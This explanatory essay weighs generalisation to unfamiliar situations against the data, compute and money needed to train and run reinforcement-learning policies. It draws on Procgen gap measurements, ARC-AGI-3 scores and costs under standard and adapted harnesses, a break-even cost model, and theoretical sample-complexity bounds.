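# Generalisation to unfamiliar situations and computational efficiency: which makes a learned policy useful?

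## Policies, task definitions and the costs of learning them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The agent can be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot's joints or the software behind a website. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is now usually a neural network. A policy that does well in training may do badly once something in its surroundings changes. Methods that guard against this often require more computation or human effort, and some make the policy perform worse in ordinary conditions.

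The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to states or actions. For a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse, the state is its position and load, and the actions are its movements. The dynamics determine how far it moves when its wheels turn and what happens when it drives into a shelf. The reward could be 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state is known, earlier history does not help predict the future.

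The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, a sum over the whole future in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery on the tenth step is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, at the start, and a delivery on the twentieth step about 0.14. The robot therefore earns a higher return by taking the short route, even without an explicit rule about speed. The value of a policy is the return it earns on average, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. Although the reward alone does not determine the optimal policy, Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward and dynamics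 together determine it exactly.

### Four ways for a situation to be unfamiliar

A Markov decision process describes one world, so a theory of unfamiliar worlds needs a family of them. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, built one by adding a hidden, static parameter, the context, on which both dynamics and rewards depend. Their example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device, and which has to infer the type of customer from a visitor's behaviour. In the warehouse, the context could be the floor plan, the mass of the parcel or the friction of the floor. It stays constant during an episode, which is one complete run of the task, and may change before the next. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, considers this too rigid because a robot that leaves a paved path to let a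 pedestrian pass meets a new surface mid-episode. Most existing work nonetheless keeps the context fixed within an episode.

With contexts in hand, zero-shot generalisation has an exact meaning. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem by a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The policy's score is its expected return on the test contexts, with no further training there and no data from them beforehand. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels come from a random seed, the standard procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then to test on the full range of levels. (The usual measure of what gets lost on the way is the generalisation gap, average training score minus average held-out score, which is the field's headline number according to *What Does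 a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026).)

The definition still allows a policy to adapt within an episode. A policy with memory can use the first moments of a run to identify its environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) describes a single racing policy tested on 100 vehicles it was not trained on. Training uses each vehicle's context, but at test time the context is hidden and the policy must infer it, for instance from its recent interactions with the track.

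How unfamiliar a test is depends on the conditions a policy was trained on. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, write the context as $\theta$, a set of physical properties such as mass, friction, damping and actuator strength, which training draws from a distribution $p_{\text{train}}$. The support of that distribution is the range of contexts it can produce. If training draws parcel masses between 1 and 5 kilograms, a parcel of 3.7 kilograms is in support even if no training run used exactly that mass, and a parcel of 8 kilograms is out of support. Hamed and colleagues trained policies on five ranges of increasing width and tested them all on the same shifted dynamics, which lay wholly outside the two narrowest ranges, partly outside the middle one and inside the two widest. A report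 of good generalisation therefore means little unless it also gives the training range.

When several properties vary, there is also an intermediate case. For example, training might include heavy parcels on dry floors and light parcels on wet floors, while the test is a heavy parcel on a wet floor. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, because each value is familiar but the combination is new. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers one of the hardest cases, in which an agent trains in a single context and must cope with others.

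Situations also differ in what is new about them. Self-driving cars, which Kirk and colleagues use as an illustration, can face all four kinds of change. Night or rain changes the appearance of the scene, another city changes the layout, another road surface changes the dynamics, and another destination changes the goal.

Neural-network policies can fail badly when the appearance of their environment changes, even if the task is the same and people would barely notice the difference. According to *Reward as Observation* (2026), typical policies depend so heavily on the observations they trained on that they need full retraining when the observation space changes. The paper's remedy is to train a policy that relies on reward signals instead of images or sensor readings, then use it to train a new observation-based policy in the changed environment.

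Whether a change in layout counts as a change in dynamics depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state includes the position of every shelf, a rearranged warehouse is just a different starting state, which is how Kirk and colleagues classify it. If the state includes only the robot's own position, a new shelf changes the dynamics, because moving forward now ends in a collision. This second definition suits questions about unexpected obstacles, and it treats both an obstacle and a slippery floor as changes in dynamics.

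A new goal changes the reward function but not the dynamics. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalises this as a family of problems that share everything but their rewards, and it rules out both fine-tuning and planning at test time. The agent still needs some indication of the new goal, such as the delivery address for the parcel robot, because it cannot infer this from training.

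Researchers have studied these changes very unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 varied the layout or starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. This is largely because it is easier to repaint or rearrange a simulated room than to build a physics engine with adjustable laws. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also observes that work on new goals tends to assume fixed dynamics, while work on new dynamics tends to assume a fixed goal. In that paper's small grid worlds, an agent trained with both varying reached 93.6% policy accuracy on unseen combinations. Accuracy was 91.3% when only the dynamics varied in training and 86.8% when only the reward did, so practice with one kind of change helped with the other but did not replace it.

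### Four things that learning and acting use up

Papers on new algorithms most often measure how efficiently an agent learns by counting the interactions, or steps in the environment, it needs to reach a given score. An algorithm that needs few is called sample-efficient. Someone waiting for a finished policy may care more about wall-clock time, the hours between the start of training and a usable policy.

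Hamed and colleagues compared three algorithms across 18 continuous-control tasks, measuring both the interactions and the wall-clock time each needed. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from experience gathered by its current policy, then discards it. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. TD-MPC2 also learns a model of the dynamics, which it uses to plan. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions, as expected. But PPO often reached competitive performance in less wall-clock time, because it can learn from many simulated copies of the task running in parallel.

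Suppose algorithm A needs 100 million steps to learn a task and algorithm B needs 1 million. In parallel simulation, A runs 100,000 steps a second and finishes in about 17 minutes. B does so much computation between steps that it runs only 100 a second and takes nearly three hours. On a single physical robot that acts 20 times a second, B takes 14 hours and A takes 58 days. Which algorithm is more efficient therefore depends on whether each step uses a tiny fraction of a graphics chip's time or requires a robot to move.

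The ranking by wall-clock time also depends partly on current software. Hamed and colleagues ran the algorithms in their commonly used forms, and they note that other groups are making progress on running SAC with massive parallelism. The difference in speed may therefore shrink, though the difference in data reuse is inherent to the algorithms.

Agents also need computation after training, to choose their actions. McGill University's lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (2026) contrast reflexes or habits with thinking. A stored policy is like a habit, since it turns a state into an action with one pass through the network. An agent that thinks uses a model of the dynamics to predict where candidate actions would lead, then compares the results and picks an action. It repeats this computation at every step for as long as it is in service, possibly on a small battery-powered computer, and neither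 the interaction count nor the training time includes it. The extra computation can make the agent more flexible. When one part of a problem changes, other parts stay the same, as the slides note, and an agent with a model can keep using the parts of the model that still hold.

Human demonstrations are the remaining resource used to learn policies. Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example of a task that is easier to demonstrate than to specify. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and much else, and although both men could drive, neither thought he could write down the exact weights. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions directly. It takes people's time but needs no trial and error in the environment.

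Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrator appears to be maximising, and then computes a policy from it. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as "has just hit another car". They proved that a number of demonstrations roughly proportional to $k$ is enough to match the expert closely, however many states the problem has. But most such algorithms rerun reinforcement learning every time they revise their estimate of the reward, which takes an extremely large amount of computation in large domains, according to *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*.

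### Why coping and cheapness pull apart

A policy may be useful because it copes with unfamiliar situations, or because people can train it in the time available and run it on the hardware they have. Kirk and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning is often neither safe nor sample-efficient enough to learn after deployment, so a policy has to work reasonably well as soon as it is deployed. But a robot arm that will repeat one motion behind a fence for ten years doesn't need to cope with changed surroundings, and spending money on that ability would be a waste.

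Biedenkapp explains why a policy that works across many situations usually performs less well in particular ones. Domain randomisation, a common way to make policies general, trains a policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. The policy typically has no direct access to the context, so it learns behaviour that works well on average but is often suboptimal in any particular world. Biedenkapp's toy example has a context that is 0 or 1, an action that is 0 or 1, and a reward of 1 when the two differ. A specialist trained only in context 0 always chooses 1, which earns a reward of 1 every time in that context and nothing in the other. A policy that must serve both contexts without knowing which one it faces can do no better than an average of 0.5. The example is exaggerated, as Biedenkapp says, but milder versions of the problem occur whenever the best action depends on something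 the agent cannot see. Training against the worst possible case reduces performance in ordinary use further, because the policy becomes highly conservative.

A policy that can observe or infer the context avoids this problem, and in the toy example it earns 1 in both worlds. However, it needs either a sensor for the context or a network trained to estimate it. Simply adding the context to the policy's input does not help every algorithm and can require very different training settings.

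A policy that generalises broadly can also save money. In high-stakes uses, people may have to verify or audit a policy before it goes into service, which Kirk and colleagues expect to be expensive. If the policy can handle a new situation without being updated, it does not need another audit. Generalisation and computational efficiency do conflict, but how much depends on which costs one counts and how often the world changes.

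### The claim that the reward is the better thing to keep

Ng and Russell (2000) argued in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function, rather than a policy, is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng (2004) fairly described this claim as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, since it is a working assumption rather than a theorem.

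One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems shows what "succinct" means. It is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a full policy lists 16,384 directions, one per cell. The reward is constant within each of 64 square blocks and is zero in about nine blocks out of ten, so about six numbers and their locations define the task. Driving is harder to define, as their own remarks about it show.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out an argument about robustness and transfer that goes back to Russell. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to patch it. The reward function is unaffected because the task stays the same, as when a delivery has to be made on a wet floor.

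Some tasks cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the present state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such cases exist for each of the three types of task it examines. For example, the instruction "always turn the same way, left or right" forbids mixing left and right turns. But if a reward function makes always turning left and always turning right both optimal, then both turns are optimal at every junction, and so is any mixture of them.

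Another weakness of inferring a reward from behaviour is that many reward functions fit the same policy, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves that there is no general guarantee that a reward learned under one set of dynamics will work under another.

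Even a correct reward still has to be turned into a policy. The parcel robot's reward stays correct when a new shelf arrives, but it doesn't contain a route. A person or program has to find out where the shelf is and compute a new policy, and Ng and Russell's sentence doesn't account for that work.

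## How generalisation and cost are measured

Procgen can generate as many new levels of a game as a researcher wants, which makes it convenient for measuring generalisation. Each level has its own layout, textures and object positions. The policy receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the screen and chooses one of 15 actions. The generalisation gap is the policy's average score on the 200 training levels minus its average score on held-out levels.

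The same generator makes the training and test levels, so this is an in-support test and gives little evidence of how a policy would perform in a version of the game with different physics. The number of training levels, 200, also affects the result, because a policy that trains on more levels has less opportunity to memorise them.

### What a small gap can mean

A policy can have a gap near zero because it generalises well or because it has learned almost nothing, since a policy that plays badly everywhere does about equally badly on old and new levels. To tell these cases apart, Abhisek Keshari proposes in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers also report the score of a policy that presses buttons at random on the same levels. Running this random policy takes minutes.

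Keshari trained PPO on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps each, about a third of the usual amount. Each game had six training runs, three for each of two neural network designs. Each finished policy then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. In starpilot, a space shooter, the policies averaged 18.12 on the training levels and 18.35 on the held-out ones, compared with 1.67 for random play. The gap, training score minus held-out score, is −0.23, and the policies had clearly learned something that carried over to the held-out levels.

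In bossfight, the policies with the more standard network had barely learned to play. They scored 0.42 on training levels and 0.37 on held-out ones, on a scale that runs to about 13, while random play scored 0.01 and 0.09 on the same two sets. Yet the gap between their training and held-out scores, 0.05, is even closer to zero.

In five of the eight games, the policies clearly beat random play on held-out levels. Results for bossfight and bigfish varied too much between runs to show whether the policies beat random play. In heist, a maze game with locked doors, the reward is 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. The trained policies completed about 29% of the held-out levels, compared with about 32% for random play.

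Keshari then trained policies for three of the games for 25 million steps.

| Game | Training steps | Score on training levels | Score on held-out levels | Gap | Random play on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| starpilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| fruitbot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 |
| fruitbot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | −2.66 |
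| heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

The gap widened in all three games, but for different reasons. In starpilot the policies improved a lot on new levels and even more on training levels, so choosing the policy with the smallest gap would mean choosing a worse one. In fruitbot the held-out score fell while the training score rose. In heist the policies learned to complete more of their 200 training levels but did not measurably improve on new ones. The heist result is probably not peculiar to Keshari's setup, since the held-out curve in the original Procgen paper also ends close to random play. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the wider gaps.

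Keshari acknowledges that random play is a weak baseline. In dodgeball the policies scored 1.09 on held-out levels against 0.47 for random play, but this is below the 1.5 that Procgen's creators set as the bottom of the game's scale, which is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen. Comparing a policy with the method people already use is a more demanding test. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) simulates the heating and cooling of 6,000 buildings, split into a training set and a test set, and divides a policy's return by that of a conventional reactive controller. The rewards are penalties for discomfort and energy use, so a ratio of 0.8 means that the policy's penalties were 20% lower than the controller's.

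### One network, two policies

In games like these, a policy network outputs a probability for each action. The tester can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. In miner, a digging game, Keshari's trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions, about five times the random score of 1.17. When the same networks always took the most likely action, they scored 0.60 on the same levels, and all six runs did worse than random.

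Always choosing the likeliest action can work less well than sampling because the policy can get stuck. Suppose the network gives "up" a slightly higher probability than any other action when the player is under a rock they can't move. The likeliest-action version pushes up, the screen doesn't change, so it pushes up again until time runs out. A version that samples soon picks a different action. Keshari considers this kind of repetition plausible but did not isolate it as the cause.

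Keshari tested another explanation, that the network splits probability between buttons with the same effect. In miner, three buttons move the player left. If the network gives each of them 20% and "up" 25%, the total for left is 60%, but "up" is the most likely single button. Keshari therefore added together the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. The score in miner was 0.47, no better than before, so split probabilities are unlikely to be the main problem.

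Sampling doesn't always score higher than taking the most likely action. In fruitbot, taking the most likely action scored 25.79 and sampling scored 22.89. In starpilot, where the networks' action probabilities were most concentrated, the two rules gave about the same result. No fixed correction can therefore convert one kind of score into the other.

Keshari also read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how other researchers handle this. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for the kind of policy that PPO trains. In nine, the test code doesn't explicitly choose sampling but inherits it from a default setting or the training loop. Six report a running average over recent episodes during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. Keshari doesn't claim that any published number is wrong, and using one rule on both sets of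 levels is a fair comparison. But many researchers seem to have adopted sampling without deciding to, even though the choice of rule can change a score tenfold.

Results can also depend on which test levels Procgen draws, because its generator is unseeded by default. Keshari compared the two network designs on heist using three different draws. The p-value for the difference in held-out scores, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Whether a researcher would have reported a significant difference therefore depended on the draw.

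The study's main weakness is that its policies were not very good. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of a policy that cannot see the screen and 1 is the game's maximum. Better-trained policies often put more probability on a single action, so the choice of rule may matter less for them. The case for reporting a random score doesn't depend on this.

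### Putting cost beside the score

None of these scores includes the data or computation the policy required. The simplest way to account for them is to compare algorithms under a fixed limit. The Atari-100K test, for example, allows 100,000 interactions with each game. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that researchers have raised scores on it substantially by updating the network more times per interaction. This heavy reuse of data can amplify errors in the network's estimates and leave it less able to keep learning. It also takes more computation, which a count of interactions doesn't measure.

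A time limit is a poor measure of computation unless the hardware is also fixed. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar problems, fixes both in its competitions. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to run without internet access on four modest graphics chips, with a limit of twelve hours. To run a language model with 176 billion parameters within these limits, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single one.

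Measuring cost in money puts time and hardware on one scale. The best-documented case of scores reported alongside costs is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet devised and ARC Prize runs. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of a visual puzzle and must work out the rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence.

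The last few points can be very expensive. On the first version of ARC-AGI, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. But prices also fall quickly, so a claim that general systems are too expensive can be out of date within a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later the winning competition entry scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The ARC Prize leaderboard gives the competition's budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

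### ARC-AGI-3: the same model at 70% and 100%

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to reinforcement learning. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent must work out by acting what the rules are and how to win. ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can train on them. The test fits the definition of zero-shot generalisation that Kirk and colleagues use, as long as the agent learns only within the game. Frieder's agent did this by trying short sequences of actions and writing confirmed and rejected rules into files, without changing the network's weights.

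The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. Much like a count of training interactions, this measures experience in the environment, but in a game the agent has never played. ARC Prize sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People can solve every game, but many take more actions than the baseline or leave levels unfinished. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

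Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every frontier system ARC Prize tried scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company. Faisal reports a larger difference for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

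The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets long. When OpenAI turned on these two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. As with Keshari's miner networks, the policy changes while the weights stay the same, because a policy includes everything between the observation and the action.

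The adapted setup is also cheaper. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives the cost of complete runs by GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost of the run, standard setup | Cost of the run, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
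| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

More reasoning usually made a run cheaper, probably because a model takes more moves when it reasons less, and each move costs money. In the standard setup, runs at maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as runs with no reasoning effort and scored 27 points higher. The saving would not have been visible in a price per move or per word of output.

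These costs are for the whole test set, so they aren't directly comparable with a price per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would pay people for about 1,060 completed games at those rates. People were therefore cheaper unless the test set has more games than that. However, in the adapted setup at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

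Even the human price depends on what one counts. ARC Prize points out that most of the fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part. If one counts only the energy their brains use, priced as electricity, a game costs about 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less. Likewise, the owner of a commercial AI model sets its price, which may change while the computation stays the same.

GPT-6.2 Astra's costs may be lower, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the word fragments companies bill for. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) lists a price of $4 per task alongside the 100% ARC-AGI-3 score, but that price is for a different set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

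Mixing the two setups produces misleading comparisons. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the first score came from the adapted setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts that companies will use different settings, if they clearly report both the settings and the cost. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The adapted score seems more relevant to how well a system will cope with new games in practice, because nobody has a reason to run the model with its memory switched off. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 tests a narrow kind of unfamiliarity, since its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike a warehouse where parcels slip and people walk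 past.

### When a general policy is worth its price

Which policy to use depends not only on each policy's score and the computation it needs, but also on how often unfamiliar situations occur and how much a success is worth. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A cheap policy succeeds in 98% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and costs 0.01 per use. A general policy succeeds in 95% and 80%, and costs 0.05. Let $q$ be the share of cases that are unfamiliar and $V$ the value of a success. The average net value of each policy is then

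$$U_{\text{cheap}} = V\,[0.98(1-q) + 0.30q] - 0.01$$

$$U_{\text{general}} = V\,[0.95(1-q) + 0.80q] - 0.05$$

The general policy loses 0.03 successes per familiar case, gains 0.50 per unfamiliar case, and costs 0.04 more every time. It is the better choice when

$$0.50\,qV > 0.03\,(1-q)V + 0.04$$

Write $a$ for the loss in familiar cases, $b$ for the gain in unfamiliar ones and $c$ for the extra cost. Solving for $q$ gives the break-even share:

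$$q^* = \frac{a + c/V}{a + b}$$

If a success is worth 1, the two policies have equal net value when about 13% of cases are unfamiliar ($0.07/0.53$). When one case in twenty is unfamiliar, the more efficient policy has a higher net value than the general one, 0.936 against 0.893. When one in five is unfamiliar, the general policy has the higher net value, 0.870 against 0.834.

Changing only the value of a success moves the threshold a long way:

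| Value of a success | Share of unfamiliar cases above which the general policy wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 6.4% |

If the value of a success, $V$, is below 0.08, the general policy isn't worth using, even if every case is unfamiliar. However large $V$ is, the threshold can't fall below $0.03/0.53$, about 5.7%, because the general policy is slightly worse at familiar cases. Harm from failures raises $V$. If a success is worth 1 and a failure does harm worth 9, $V$ is 10, the difference between the two outcomes.

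Training costs are part of $c$. If the general policy costs 1,000 more to train, this adds 0.01 per use over 100,000 uses, and the threshold rises from 13% to 15%. Over 10,000 uses it adds 0.1, and the threshold is 32%. Over only 1,000 uses, the savings can't cover the extra training cost. An expensive general policy can therefore be worthwhile for a company with thousands of robots but not for a workshop with one.

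The generalisation gap is 0.68 for the efficient policy and 0.15 for the general one, whatever the value of $q$, so someone who compared only the gaps would always choose the general policy. Procgen's two scores correspond to $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, while ARC-AGI-3's hidden games correspond to $q = 1$ alone. Neither test measures the share of unfamiliar cases in a particular warehouse or on a particular road. The policy's users have to estimate that share themselves, for instance from records of how often a robot has met something that was not in its training.

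## Proofs about the training and computation that generalisation requires

The extra training and computation that a general policy needs is an input to the break-even formula. For some problems, theorists have proved a minimum amount that every algorithm needs. Most of these results concern worst cases. To prove one, a theorist constructs a task, often a contrived one, on which every method that uses less than the minimum fails.

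### Similar environments can still be hard to learn from

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that finding a policy for many environments can be practically impossible, even when the environments are nearly alike and a single policy is optimal in all of them. In their setting, an algorithm samples environments with the same states and actions. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and earns a total reward between 0 and 1. Trying one action in one state counts as one query. The algorithm has to find a policy with a high average return across the environments, using as few queries as it can.

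Two numbers describe how alike the environments are. $\xi_r$ is the largest difference between any two environments in the reward for the same action in the same state, and $\xi_{tr}$ is the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. A classical result, the simulation lemma, limits how much the value of a policy $\pi$ can vary between two environments $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

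In a 100-step episode with identical dynamics and rewards that differ by at most 0.0001 per step, the two values differ by at most 0.01. Training in one environment is then enough, and the policy can be used everywhere. If rewards can differ by 0.01 per step, the limit is 1, which is no help because every return lies between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues therefore added a further requirement. Under their condition, Weak Proximity, some policy $\pi^*$ must come within $\alpha$ of the best possible value in every environment $M$, starting from the initial state $s_0$:

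$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_M^{s_0}(\pi') - \alpha$$

This still isn't enough. They proved that even with $\alpha = 0$, identical deterministic dynamics and reward differences of about $1/H$, there are families of environments on which every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\{|A|^H,\, 2^d\}$$

queries to have an even chance of coming within 1/4 of the best policy of a simple linear kind. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. The algorithm may sample environments for free and jump straight to any state it wants to test. It can also solve any single environment quickly.

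The proof uses a branching tree. Suppose the parcel robot goes left or right at each of $H$ junctions. By the halfway point the corridors have split into $2^{H/2-1}$ separate regions. In every environment, each region contains one route that earns the full reward of 1. This route is the same across all environments in one region, but changes from one environment to the next in every other region. The robot can easily solve a single environment by entering any region, searching a little and following a trail of small rewards. But the route it finds will almost certainly be useless in other environments, and the region with the shared route can only be identified by comparing environments. With 60 junctions there are about 540 million regions to check.

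(An algorithm can rule out a region fairly cheaply by finding its route in one environment and trying it in another. The search in this particular tree therefore takes closer to $|A|^{H/2}$ queries than $|A|^H$, but that is still exponential.)

With the same tree, an algorithm can solve a new environment with substantially fewer queries than it would need from scratch only if it has already made an exponential number of queries in training. Malik and colleagues also proved a version in which the environments share their rewards and differ slightly in their dynamics.

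Their remedy, Strong Proximity, requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, including states it would never reach by itself. The tree doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that has entered the wrong region needs a different route in each environment. When Strong Proximity holds and the environments share deterministic dynamics, a simple algorithm works. At each step it samples $n$ environments, estimates the best remaining return after each action, averages over the environments and takes the action with the highest average. In the tree, these averages don't help the robot choose a turn during the first half of the journey, since every turn leaves a perfect route open in every environment.

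The number of environments to sample at each step is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2} \log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss and $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure. This grows only polynomially with $H$, which is what theorists mean by tractable. It can still be a lot. With 100 steps, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 9 million environments per step, although an algorithm may need far fewer in practice. The guarantee also assumes that only rewards vary, so it doesn't cover a warehouse where someone has moved a shelf.

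### What training can guarantee without access to the new environment

In many families of environments, no single policy is optimal everywhere. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, studied what training can achieve in that case when the training and test environments come from the same distribution $\mathbb{D}$. They distinguish two goals. A policy $\pi$ is near-optimal "in instance" if it does almost as well as a specialist in each environment, averaged over environments:

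$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mathbb{D}}\left[V_M^{\pi^*(M)} - V_M^{\pi}\right] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi^*(M)$ is the best policy for environment $M$. A policy is near-optimal "in expectation" if it does almost as well as the best single policy for the whole distribution, $\pi^*(\mathbb{D})$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mathbb{D}}\left[V_M^{\pi^*(\mathbb{D})} - V_M^{\pi}\right] \le \epsilon$$

No training method can guarantee a near-optimal policy for a particular test environment without access to that environment. Ye and colleagues prove this with environments whose best actions conflict. In some of their cases, every policy falls short of the policies specialised for each environment by at least 0.5, where the maximum return is 1. Biedenkapp's toy problem with a hidden context has the same structure. More training would not help, because the policy lacks information about which environment it is in.

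Ye and colleagues' algorithm can learn a policy that is near-optimal in expectation. The number of training environments it needs grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss, so halving the loss takes four times as many environments. The number also grows with the richness of the set of policies considered, which for a suitably smooth network is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. These rates match those for ordinary supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs. They apply to held-out situations from the training distribution, and Ye and colleagues leave other kinds of test open.

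They also asked how much training helps if the agent can later practise in the test environment for $K$ episodes. They measured this by regret, the total return an agent loses compared with the best policy for that environment. In the long run the benefit can be small. In some families of environments, even perfect knowledge of the distribution of environments reduces total regret by at most a factor of 16 as $K$ grows, because the agent's own experience eventually matters more than what it knew beforehand.

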